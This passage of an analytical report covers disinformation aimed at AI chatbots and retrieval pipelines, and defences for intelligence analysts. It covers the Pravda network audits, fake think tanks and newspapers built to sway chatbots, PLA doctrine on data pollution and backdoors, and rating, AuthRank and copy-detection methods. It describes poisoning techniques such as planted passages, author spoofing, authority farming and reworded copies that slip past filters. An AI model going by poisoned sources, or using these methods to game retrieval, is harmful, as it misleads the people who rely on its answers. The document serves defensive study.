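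The later tests may also have found a lower rate because NewsGuard's report drew wide coverage, which gave chatbots reliable pages to find about those stories. In an informal retest published in November 2025 by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims from NewsGuard's report as false and linked to fact-checkers. If publicity lowered the rate, the later results are reassuring about old claims, but an analyst can learn little from them about how chatbots would handle a claim that appeared last week.

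Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining problem to *data voids*, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches such a topic uses whatever it finds. Their audit produced 34 answers citing a Pravda site, 8% of the total. The NewsGuard prompts produced 14 of these, and the prompts on details found only in Pravda stories produced 20. The three prompts on widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if the network had thoroughly corrupted the models, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts.

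This is decent evidence against a general corruption of the models, but a deliberate campaign can also exploit gaps in coverage. Alyukov and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt that the Pravda sites are aiming at such gaps, because they copy pro-Kremlin material whether or not the Western press has covered the subject. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting the gaps. In a June 2025 article for Lawfare, Sadeghi also described how disinformation exploits data voids. The two sides therefore agree on much of the mechanism and differ mainly over whether the gaps are exploited intentionally and how often this works.

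Alyukov and colleagues conclude that ordinary users rarely see this material, because they would have to ask very specific questions about poorly covered topics. That is worrying for an intelligence service, whose analysts routinely ask such questions. An analyst might ask whether a battery moved to a particular port last week, and an adversary could be the first to publish anything about it.

Results also differed widely between chatbots. Almost all the Pravda citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, which cited a Pravda site in roughly 30% of its 104 answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever cited the network, but it supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers. That is about 14 of the 21 answers in the whole audit that did so. A team that searched its summaries only for links to known Pravda sites would have missed most of the false claims.

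Many of the answers that cited Pravda sites handled them carelessly. Only four used the link to support a false claim, but just one of the other 30 identified the site itself as a source of disinformation. About a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which would lead a reader to think that two comparable sources disagreed.

Neither audit shows how much of this the network caused. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same questions with the network's pages removed from the search results and compare the answers. Both audits tested chatbots from early 2025, which newer models have long since replaced.

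### False institutes

In August 2026, reporters exposed a campaign that put more effort into appearing credible. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy resembled an American think tank and published reports about Israel and the Palestinians, with footnotes and tables of contents but no named authors. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* traced it to Piro, a firm that had received $900,000 for working for the Israeli government. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) also reported that Israel was paying for the site.

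The site produced about a hundred reports and more than half a million words in nine days, with 73 of the reports appearing within two days, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the reports through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. GPTZero classed all 12 as machine-written, 11 with high confidence. A real think tank of any size could hardly publish that fast, so the rate of output alone would have been a good reason for a pipeline to hold the site's reports for human review.

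Piro's website offers content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility", though its agreement filed with the US Justice Department doesn't explicitly mention influencing AI. Its co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the work was meant to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. Some of the reports contradict the Israeli government. One found weak evidence that foreign funding of universities explains antisemitic incidents, a theory the Israeli prime minister has promoted. Whether or not Piro intended it, such reports could build trust in its other content, as accurate information did for the double agent Garbo. A filter that checks individual documents for one-sidedness would probably pass them.

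The site did disclose its sponsor, in a small notice at the bottom of the page. Software that copies web pages often keeps only the article, in which case the notice would never reach the summariser. One report, Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), is dated 25 June and marked as updated on 6 August, the day the site began publishing, according to Responsible Statecraft. The June date may be when the report was written. Because a printed date can make a new site look established, a pipeline should record when it first collected each page.

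Nobody seems to have measured whether the Hanover reports changed any chatbot's answers. In *A Fictitious Institute and Hundreds of Articles*, a report for the Israeli news site ynet, Wolman (2026) wrote that official sources conceded that millions had gone into the wider effort and that the results so far were far from impressive. Their admission is more believable than the claims in Piro's advertising, because officials gain little by admitting failure, while claiming success helps contractors win business. Alyukov and colleagues say Russian campaigns also often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

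There is some evidence that a related Israeli campaign, run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, had an effect. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reports that a company Parscale's firm invests in built nine websites and a mock AI platform, then checked whether the platform picked up the sites' content. An attacker can therefore test material on an imitation of a pipeline without touching the real one. In July 2026 the news site Drop Site reported that several chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, had trained on material from the sites, and that others often cited them without mentioning the campaign. Outsiders can easily check the citations, but they would find it much harder to establish that a chatbot trained on the material, because it can produce the same sentence after finding the page in a live search.

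A Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to build a research institute with papers and an index, and listed real experts who had never agreed to take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026). Some of the experts worked at the Council. The institute's posts reached few people, but a pipeline that raised a document's score when a known expert's name appeared on the site would have rated the institute's papers as more credible. A message to any of the experts would have exposed the deception.

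### False local newspapers

In October 2026 the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reported on a network of fake local news sites in 14 US states. By June 2024 NewsGuard had already counted 1,265 sites that pose as independent local news while serving political or corporate interests, slightly more than the 1,213 daily newspapers left in the country (WLRN, 2026). Most are domestic businesses with no foreign intelligence service behind them.

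The best measurement of the effect on chatbots comes from Dougan's older network, which included sites posing as newspapers, such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post". In NewsGuard's 2024 audit, chatbots repeated stories from a set of sources that included these sites in 31.75% of answers. The stories had also spread through social media, so the audit can't separate the effect of the newspaper disguise from the effect of repetition elsewhere.

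A fake local newspaper is useful to an adversary because analysts value local reporting. In the port case, the regional newspaper is one of three original sources for the battery's arrival, and two original sources are against it. If the paper is three weeks old and its correspondent doesn't exist, the sources are split two against two. Somebody can check this fairly easily by looking up when the paper registered its web address, looking for older issues or phoning the newsroom.

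### Military doctrine

Armed forces have begun to write about corrupting an opponent's data as a method of warfare, and Chinese writing on the subject is the best publicly documented. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides "counter-AI warfare" into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, recommends attacking all three at once.

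Attacks on data include feeding junk or altered examples into an opponent's systems and changing how equipment appears to sensors. Coatings and transmitters can give one vehicle the radar, heat and engine-vibration patterns of another. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weak points, so that it runs fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to flooding the battlefield with electronic noise that occupies the opponent's machines. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists data pollution and the insertion of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

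The PLA has practised some of this as well as written about it. In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signals of units that weren't there. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting picked the decoys as targets, and its guns gave away their own positions by firing at them. It lost more than half of its firing units. Both sides were Chinese and the account comes from the winning commander, so the result is weak evidence of how a foreign army's systems would cope.

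Most of this doctrine concerns sensors and targeting, but deceiving a sensor can also corrupt a written summary. Chinese companies sell full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. If an adversary parked one at the port, an image-description model might output "radar vehicle on the quay", and the summariser would receive only that sentence.

The number of possible targets is growing. Probasco notes that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI systems to support military decisions, from logistics to cyber operations, and that the growth of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy.

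PLA writers expect opponents to try the same on them. PLA Daily has warned that commanders can become dependent on the technology, and recommends adding deception to simulations so that they practise spotting and overruling a machine's bad advice. Later commentary argued for war games that would show instructors when and why officers override a wrong algorithm. Newer Chinese guidance sets rules for how units collect, label and track data from start to finish.

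## Rating sources before a model reads them

Garbo and Curveball did so much damage because the people who used their reports trusted them. People who know a source, such as the officer who runs an informant, can help judge how far to trust it. A pipeline can use their judgement only if they record it in a form that software can attach to every report. Intelligence services have had such a form since the Second World War.

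### The Admiralty scale

The Admiralty scale, which NATO also uses, gives each report a letter for the source's *reliability*, based on its record and access, and a number for *credibility*, or how believable that piece of information is. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training company, the scale let the British Admiralty compare reports of the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart.

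Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces the definitions from a 2003 NATO standard, which NATO has since replaced. In shortened form they are:

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, with some doubt in this case | 2 | Probably true: earlier reports make it likely, but its independence is uncertain |
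| C | Fairly reliable: occasional past use gives some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: lacks confirmation but fits the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: past use has shown it deserves no confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or known behaviour |
| F | Cannot be judged: no past use | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

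Officers are supposed to judge the letter and the number independently, so a report from a usually reliable source can be a B6. In the port case, the partner's informant might be a B and the anonymous poster an F.

F and 6 mean that nobody can judge yet, so they aren't the worst grades. Software that converts the letters to the numbers 1 to 6 will rank a new source below one known to be unreliable.

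The definitions also vary between versions of the scale. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) sets out a version in which a 4 means that the information is possible but there is no other information about it. The first report of a battery at a port would get a 4 under that wording but could get a 6 under NATO's 2003 wording. A pipeline that takes in reports from several services therefore needs to record which version the rater used.

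Credibility ratings are awkward to use in a pipeline because they depend on which other reports the rater had seen that day. A credibility rating of 1 means that another source confirmed the information, so a summariser that also reads that source's report counts the same agreement twice. Reliability ratings have less of this problem, so they are a better starting point for weighting sources.

### What US analysts must say about their sources

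The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets nine standards for finished analysis in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203 or ICD 203. The first requires analysts to describe in words the quality and credibility of their sources, and lists factors such as age, accuracy, access, motivation, bias and "possible denial and deception".

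ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Likelihood terms have fixed ranges, with "likely" meaning 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst might write that the battery is likely at the port and, in the next sentence, that her confidence is low because most reports repeat one post. A summariser that merges the two sentences loses the distinction between likelihood and confidence.

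Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or ICD 206, the analyst adds a numbered endnote whenever part of the analysis depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original source that has the information in usable form. In the port case, one citation of the anonymous post would replace six citations of websites. A *source descriptor* explains what affects the quality of a single source. A *source summary statement* covers all the sources together, including which matter most and where they corroborate or conflict with each other. ICD 206 strongly encourages summary statements but does not require them.

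Under the exceptions in ICD 206, an agency in a crisis may send out its analysis without the sourcing and has up to 30 days to reissue it with the sourcing. A pipeline that stored the first version would keep the conclusions without the caveats unless someone replaced it with the second. Agencies also remove sourcing before a public release and may cut some of it from copies at a lower classification. A partner service could easily be working from one of those copies.

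ODNI issued another standard in December 2024 on how agencies cite open-source and commercial information, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network. Neither of the two older directives calls for Admiralty ratings or specifies how much weight to give a source. A human reader can use a sentence like "the source has direct access but may want to exaggerate", but a program that ranks passages needs a number.

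### How consistently people rate

Icard reviews experiments on the Admiralty scale going back to 1968, when Baker, McKendry and Mace analysed 695 ratings that US intelligence officers had given during field exercises. In 87% of them, the letter and number were at the same level, as in A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone accounted for 75%. The officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. When the letter and number differed, the source got the better grade in 75 ratings and the worse grade in 12.

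Some matching is expected, since good sources tend to provide good information. But a match rate of 87% suggests that many officers were making one judgement and writing it down twice. A grade shared by three in four reports is also of little use to a pipeline for telling those reports apart.

The officers' credibility ratings differed from the instructor's solution about 49% of the time, and their reliability ratings about 15% of the time. This is another reason to prefer the letter, which rates reliability. Attempts to attach probabilities to the scale's wording also gave inconsistent results. In one experiment that Icard describes, officers took "probable" to mean 51% on average, but individual answers ranged from 10% to 99%.

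The same person can also interpret ratings inconsistently. In a 1975 experiment, Samet gave US Army captains reports on two camps, each with a different rating, such as A3 and C1, and asked which camp was more likely to be attacked. He then asked them to give each rating a probability. In about a third of cases, the probabilities did not match the captain's earlier choice.

Researchers don't agree on which rating influences the other. Icard concludes that officers treat credibility as the main dimension and use reliability to adjust it, and he proposes a formal scoring method that works the same way. Miron, Patten and Halpin found in 1978 that people who assign the ratings may instead infer credibility from the source. Starting from credibility seems risky when deception is likely, because an adversary can write a false report to fit what analysts already believe.

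Most of these experiments are old, and many used exercises rather than live intelligence, but their results agree that the full scale has more levels than its users can distinguish. Icard notes that officers tend to group each dimension into about three levels, so a pipeline that stores only low, medium or high for each probably loses little information.

### Turning a rating into a weight

*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (Kantor, Egan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what goes wrong when ratings are only words. If two organisations each report the same threat with medium confidence, the recipient can't tell from the word "medium" whether to become more confident, because the two reports agree, or less, because neither organisation was sure.

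A likelihood ratio is the probability of a report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The analyst updates her prior odds by multiplying them by this ratio. Any ratio above 1 makes the claim more likely, even if the source is only modestly confident, provided the reports are independent.

Suppose an honest source reports a battery with probability *t* when there is one and *f* when there isn't. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, the ratio *t*/*f* is 4. In the port case, the prior odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 1, so one such report raises the chance of a battery from 20% to 50%.

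Now suppose there is a probability *p* that an adversary controls the source and makes it report a battery regardless. If the battery is there, the report arrives either from an honest source that saw it, with probability (1 − *p*)*t*, or from a captured one, with probability *p*. The same reasoning applies if the battery isn't there, with *f* in place of *t*. The likelihood ratio becomes:

((1 − *p*)*t* + *p*) / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *p*)

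With *p* = 0.1, this is 0.82 divided by 0.28, or 2.93. With *p* = 0.3, it is 0.86 divided by 0.44, or 1.95. The table compares this ordinary source with an excellent one that is right 99% of the time when honest.

| Probability of capture | Ratio, ordinary source | Chance of a battery after its report | Ratio, excellent source | Chance of a battery after its report | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
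| 0 | 4 | 50% | 99 | 96% | No limit |
| 0.01 | 3.86 | 49% | 49.8 | 93% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.93 | 42% | 9.1 | 69% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.95 | 33% | 3.2 | 45% | 3.3 |

The last column is 1/*p*, the upper limit on the ratio. The numerator is at most (1 − *p*) + *p* = 1 because *t* is at most 1, and the denominator is at least *p* because *f* is at least 0. A source with perfect eyesight and a one-in-ten chance of capture therefore can't multiply the odds by more than 10.

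The possibility of capture lowers the ratio most for the best sources. At *p* = 0.1, the ordinary source loses about a quarter of its ratio and the excellent source loses nine tenths. Once a source is good enough, finding out who controls it helps much more than improving its access or skill.

The formula also needs to match what the adversary wants. The port official's government might want to hide a battery, in which case a captured official will deny it whether or not it exists. A denial from an honest official with the same accuracy would reduce the chance of a battery from 20% to 6%. If there is a 50% chance that the official is under orders to deny it, his denial reduces the chance of a battery only to 14%. His confirmation would be much more convincing than his denial if his government wanted the battery hidden.

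Choosing *p* is the hard part, because a reliability letter mostly summarises past accuracy, which is a guide to *t* and *f*. If a captured source sends true reports as often as an honest one until a critical moment, a hundred correct reports before then don't change the probability of capture. The service shouldn't convert an A directly into a tiny *p*, but has to estimate *p* from other evidence, such as how it found the source, who could put pressure on the source, and whether past reports harmed the adversary.

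Nobody will know *p* to two decimal places, but for an ordinary source the weight changes little with *p* when *p* is low. A rough choice between 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 is still better than the usual unstated assumption that *p* is zero.

### AuthRank, which computes ratings from the documents

Experts can't grade every blog that a crawler finds. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) automatically scores each document based on its relations to the others in the store. It is designed for cyber threat intelligence, where new information is hard to verify and attackers can easily copy the style of a genuine report.

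The method first infers which documents build on which, because stores of threat reports rarely contain explicit citations, and a citation may be there to refute the earlier work. It takes pairs of documents whose embeddings are fairly similar and uses a language model, Gemma 2, to score from 0 to 1 how far one continues the other. The score becomes the weight of an inferred citation from the later document to the earlier one.

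The next step is PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Each document starts with an equal authority score of 0.15 divided by the number of documents. It passes on 85% of its own score to the documents it cites, in proportion to the weights of the links. A document therefore scores well if many documents cite it, and better if those documents also score well.

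This favours old documents, which have had more time to attract citations. Jia and colleagues correct for this by keeping a document's score unchanged for a set period and then reducing it by one percentage point a month. A document 20 months past the period keeps 80% of its score. They also add the average score of each author's earlier documents, so that a new report by an established author doesn't start at zero. Finally, they rescale the totals so that the lowest-scoring document in the store gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

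When someone asks a question, the pipeline uses similarity to retrieve twice as many passages as it needs, re-ranks them by AuthRank and keeps the top half. Filtering for relevance first prevents a famous but irrelevant document from displacing a useful one. The model also receives the scores, with instructions to take them into account, though it may not do so.

### How well it worked

Jia and colleagues tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a standard set of questions with documents that answer them. They added one to five poisoned documents per question, and AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. MS MARCO has no authors or dates, so this result covers only the citation score, not the time decay, the author credit or the rule that only later documents can cite earlier ones.

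They also collected about 300 excerpts on hacking groups, from security companies, news outlets and Wikipedia. For each of five questions, they planted ten passages among the excerpts to support a false answer.

| Question | True answer | Planted answer | AuthRank of best genuine document | AuthRank of best planted document | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind Cozy Bear? | Russia | China | 0.92 | 0.31 | Correct |
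| What kind of group is Fancy Bear? | State-sponsored | Independent firm | 0.87 | 0.29 | Correct |
| Whom does Lazarus Group attack? | Financial and cryptocurrency firms | Education and open-source software | 0.85 | 0.33 | Correct |
| What is Scattered Spider for? | Crime | Testing companies' security | None retrieved | 0.22 | No answer |
| What does "Scattered Spider" mean? | A criminal group | A desert spider | 0.94 | 0.25 | Correct |

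In the Cozy Bear case, the search returned only one genuine article among the planted ones, and the model still followed it. That is a good result for a method that never checks the content. For the fourth question, the search returned only planted passages, and the model correctly declined to answer.

However, the five questions are about well-known groups and have long-established answers, so a method that rewards established documents should do well on them. Jia and colleagues describe the five cases as illustrative, not statistically meaningful. They also don't report how the model answered the same questions without AuthRank.

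Their other case is closer to what an intelligence service fears. They wrote a blog post in the role of an attacker who calls a web domain harmless before using it to spread malware. No genuine document mentioned the domain. Without AuthRank, the model relied on the post and answered that the domain was benign. With AuthRank, the post scored only 0.05, and the model answered that it didn't have enough reliable information to tell.

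### First reports

AuthRank could have done the same to an honest researcher who was the first to warn that the domain belonged to an attacker. It bases a document's authority on later documents, and a first report has none yet. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this as a real drawback, because first disclosures matter most in cyber threat intelligence. They did not measure how often the method suppresses genuine new reports. The author credit helps only if the author already has documents in the store.

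The Admiralty scale can produce a similar result. A new source with new information gets F6 under the 2003 definitions, so a filter that accepts only B2 or better discards it. In the port case, the regional newspaper's correspondent may have been the first person to see the launchers, and part of the service's job is to hear from people like him early.

Using the rating as a weight does less harm than using it as a filter. Suppose a team knows so little about a source that it sets the probability of capture at 0.5. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the report raises the estimated chance of a battery from 20% to 27%. That small increase is enough to justify asking the satellite company for another image. With a re-ranking step that keeps only the top five passages, the same report would have no effect.

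A team can also decide whether an analyst sees a report separately from how much the report moves the estimate. For instance, it could reserve some of the analyst's reading time for new sources whose claims would matter if true and are quick to check. An adversary could fill that time with false reports, so the team has to limit how many reports it sends the analyst this way and accept that some genuine first reports will be left out.

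### Adversaries who earn a good rating

Jia and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about AuthRank. They say a better-informed attacker could cheat by *author spoofing* (publishing under a respected name) or *authority farming* (deliberately building up a score). Double agents farmed authority by supplying true reports, and language models have made it much easier to produce respectable documents in bulk.

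AuthRank's author credit looks particularly easy for an attacker to build up. Because it is an average, an author with one successful article gets the same credit as an author with fifty equally successful ones. A formula that gave less credit to authors with few articles would at least make the attacker work longer.

Attackers can also target the links. Jia and colleagues noticed that the language model sometimes linked clean documents to malicious ones, largely because the malicious ones also contained correct information. Copying also creates links. Suppose the store held only the ten port reports, and only the six website articles were similar enough to link, each to all the earlier ones with equal weight. On the citation score alone, the first article would score almost five times as high as the satellite image, and the first five articles would take all five places. The other documents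 in a real archive would weaken this effect, but the pipeline still needs to find copies before it counts links.

Some rival methods also use negative links, which let one document count against another. Jia and colleagues left these out of AuthRank because an attacker could use them to push down legitimate documents. That was probably wise, since discrediting an honest source is one of the attacker's aims in the threat model.

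### Lists, track records and signatures

As one remedy, Jia and colleagues propose giving the starting share of authority in the PageRank step only to documents by a small set of verified authors. Six websites that linked only to each other would then score zero, however many articles they published. Another proposal is to require agreement from several authors.

Practitioners already use lists of trusted sources. Kantor and colleagues interviewed eight cybersecurity experts and ran an online panel. Acting first on threat reports from organisations on a "trusted" list was one of the practices with strong support. A policy expert told them that the source mattered more than the data, which people can easily manipulate, and that "trust is earned". Kantor and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the results don't test whether the experts' recommendations work against an adversary.

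A list of trusted sources is hard to game because people decide who joins it. But it shuts out newcomers, which makes the first-disclosure problem worse, and an adversary can use it to choose which sources to capture. Membership should therefore lower the estimated probability *p* that a source has been captured, but not to zero. If *p* is 0.01, a report from even an otherwise perfect source can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 100.

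Track records are fairer to newcomers. The team stores each claim with its date, waits for evidence that settles it, and then scores the source. The first source to report a correct claim should get the credit, which gives sources some reward for disclosing early. AuthRank, by contrast, counts later documents that agree, whether or not anyone established the facts. The team should also be cautious about short records. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a source with ten correct reports out of ten gets an estimated accuracy of 11 in 12, or 92%.

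Many intelligence claims are never clearly confirmed or refuted, and those that are may not be typical. If the battery leaves before anyone checks, a correct report adds nothing to the correspondent's record. An adversary can also build a good record on easy claims, so the team should score topics separately and give more credit for reports that harm the adversary's interests. Even then, the record mainly improves the estimates of *t* and *f*. The team can use it to detect capture only if the captured source has already lied about something the team could check.

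*Signed provenance* deals with impersonation. A publisher signs a file with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that secret key and that the file hasn't changed since. If each later step, such as cropping or translating, adds its own signed entry, the file carries a history that software can check. Kantor and colleagues recommended in 2017 that every cyber report state whether it was the first account of an incident or a secondary one. They left the reporting and use of provenance for further research.

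Signatures stop an adversary from gaining an established author's credit just by typing the author's name. Lists and track records depend on this, because they are useless if anyone can pose as an established author. Signatures also protect stored reports, which an insider might otherwise edit.

But a signature only shows where a report came from, and the report can still be false. If the satellite company signs its image of the port, the analyst knows that the company released that image, but she still doesn't know whether there is a launcher under the warehouse roof. The official can sign a false denial, and an informant working for the other side can send authentic reports. In the capture formula, a valid signature justifies lowering the part of *p* that comes from impersonation or tampering. The part that comes from recruitment, threats or deception stays the same, as does the risk that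 someone stole the key.

A missing signature is, on its own, only weak evidence that a report is false. Many honest local newspapers will never sign anything, and ordinary software may strip a signature when it copies or converts a file. If the pipeline treated every unsigned report as false, the adversary's best response would be to sign its own material, which takes almost no effort.

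## Tracing reports to a common origin

A rating describes one source at a time, so it can't show that six websites copied the same anonymous post. The analyst needs to know which reports share an origin before adding up the evidence.

The ten port reports might come from only two original sources, which would give the analyst two pieces of evidence instead of ten. Suppose the newspaper's correspondent never visited the quay and took his story from the anonymous post, and the partner's informant then read about the battery in the newspaper. All eight "yes" reports would go back to the post. If the port official based the denial on the satellite company's published image, both "no" reports would go back to the image.

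### How copies change the estimate

The analyst gives each root a likelihood ratio. She chooses 1.5 for the anonymous post, 3 for the newspaper and 4 for the partner's human source. The official's denial is slightly more likely if there is no battery, so she gives it 1/1.5. She gives 1/8 to the satellite image, which shows no launchers.

If the reports are independent, she can multiply these ratios. The newspaper and the human source together multiply the odds by 12, and the official and the image together divide them by 12, so these four cancel out and only the post changes her odds. Counting the post six times multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 6, or 11.4, which turns her prior odds of 1 to 4 into 2.8 to 1. Counting it once gives odds of 1.5 to 4.

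| How the analyst groups the reports | Roots | Combined ratio | Chance of a battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report separately | 10 | 11.4 | 74% |
| The six websites as one root | 5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The websites as one root, and the newspaper and human source as another | 4 | 0.5 | 11% |
| All "yes" reports from the post, all "no" reports from the image | 2 | 0.19 | 4% |

The first row contains a *false split*, which counts one root as several. If the correspondent and the human source found out separately, the third row contains a *false merge*, which counts several roots as one. In that row, the merged pair keeps the higher of its two ratios, 4. The analyst starts from the same ratios in every row, so the range from 4% to 74% comes entirely from how she groups the reports.

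### From reports to roots

First, a model splits each report into claims, because two articles can share a root for one claim and have separate roots for another, as Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) explain in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*. The newspaper article might contain the correspondent's own sighting of launchers and a sentence about a closed pier, copied from the official's press release. The article would then belong to one group for the claim about the battery and another for the claim about the pier. The model should also keep small details, such as the number of launchers and the spelling of the quay's name, because they help reveal copying.

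Next, software looks for copies and paraphrases. A *hash* is a short code computed from a text, and identical texts get identical codes. MinHash, a related technique, estimates how many short runs of words two texts share, so it also finds lightly edited copies. Neither works well on a thorough rewrite. Liu and colleagues wrote 96 sets of four texts, each set retelling one invented marketing brief in different genres. Hashing and MinHash matched no texts within a set. Comparing embeddings grouped every set correctly and also kept apart the texts in another 96 sets, which had separate origins. The researchers built all the texts from tidy templates and describe the result as a sanity check.

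An attacker can make a common origin harder to trace by rewording copies of the same false claim. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested groups of six differently worded passages that all supported the same false answer. Near-duplicate filters caught identical copies every time, but reworded ones got past them. Using embeddings to catch the remaining 14.2% raised the false-positive rate ninefold on legitimate pairs of texts about the same topic. This is a serious problem in the port case, because two honest witnesses to the same launchers will write similar reports. A team should treat similarity as a reason to look for a shared root, and merge the reports only if it finds one.

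The third step is to follow citations, links and phrases such as "according to local media". An article may link to the newspaper for the port's history but take its claim about the battery from the post. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, distinguishes between whether a citation is present and whether the cited text supports the claim. Recording the length of the chain also helps, because anyone who relays a claim can drop a qualifier such as "reportedly". *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a study of misinformation among groups of language models, counts a direct citation of the original source as one step and adds a step each time another message relays it. A website that quotes the post is one step away, and a website that quotes that website is two.

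Timing can show who copied whom, because a copy must appear after its original. If the newspaper published first, the anonymous poster may have copied it. The post would then add no evidence, and the estimate in the port case would fall from 27% to 20%. Dates can also mislead. In 2008, an old article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy resurfaced, and investors took it for news and sold the company's shares. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) lists this "second bankruptcy" among its examples of false information spreading across sources. This is another reason to record when the pipeline first collected each page.

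The team then groups the reports by root and notes why each report belongs in its group. If it can't decide whether one of the websites had its own witness, it can run the calculation both ways and show the analyst both answers. One extra witness of the same quality as the poster would raise the port estimate from 27% to 36%.

Finally, the pipeline counts each root once. It should still keep more than one article from a group, because a later article may include a detail from the root that an earlier one left out. Liu and colleagues remove exact repeats within a group and keep the passages that add information. Ordinary software should do the counting. In *Split the Labor* (2026), Wu proposes that a language model read each source and fill in a short record with the claim, a reliability level, the reasoning and the provenance. Fixed arithmetic then combines the records. Wu shows that adding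 up votes and acting above a fixed total works badly, because the same total represents a different level of certainty as the number of sources changes.

### Shared errors as a sign of copying

Reports often don't cite their sources. Database researchers faced this problem when they combined facts from many websites, such as who wrote a book or where a scientist works. They use the term *truth discovery* for working out which of several conflicting values is correct while also estimating how accurate each source is. The simplest method is to take the value most sources give, but this fails when sources copy each other.

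*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses shared errors as a clue that sources have a common origin. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two good sources will often agree on the right answer without any contact, but they will rarely choose the same wrong answer by chance.

Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each question has ten possible wrong answers. If the sources are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.004. If one source instead copies 80% of its answers from the other and answers the rest independently, these probabilities rise to 0.768 and 0.161. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while a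 shared error multiplies them by 40. Each disagreement divides the odds by 5. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives a similar example with US state capitals, in which two sources with the same errors had a 0.00004 probability of being independent, compared with 0.79 for two sources that shared four correct answers.

The question about the battery is a poor test for copying because it has only two possible answers. With one possible wrong answer instead of ten, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 4. Small details are more useful. If all six websites give the same wrong name for the quay, they almost certainly share a source. The team can also search the sites' older articles for shared mistakes, though a new site won't have older articles to search.

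The method detects copying from shared errors, but it can't identify the errors until it has discounted the copies. *Data Fusion* (2015), a later account by the same three researchers, explains their solution. The program starts by treating all sources as equally accurate. It estimates which sources copied from which, uses this to estimate which answers are right, updates the accuracy of each source, and repeats until the accuracy estimates stop changing. The first round has to account for copying. Otherwise, the program accepts a false answer that has many copies and treats it as true from then on, so the copiers appear to share only correct answers.

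The program counts only the fraction of each vote that is likely to be independent. If the six websites certainly copy from each other and each copies 80% of its material, the first counts as one vote, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04 and so on, for a total of 1.25. In the port example, this would give a 29% chance of a battery. That is close to the 27% from counting the post once, and it doesn't require finding the post.

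Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, and checked its author lists against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting got 71% of the lists right. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for each store's accuracy raised it to 87%. Their best version, which also treated similar lists as partial agreement, reached 89%. Heavily copied sources may not be accurate, since a vote among only the ten most copied stores got 58% right.

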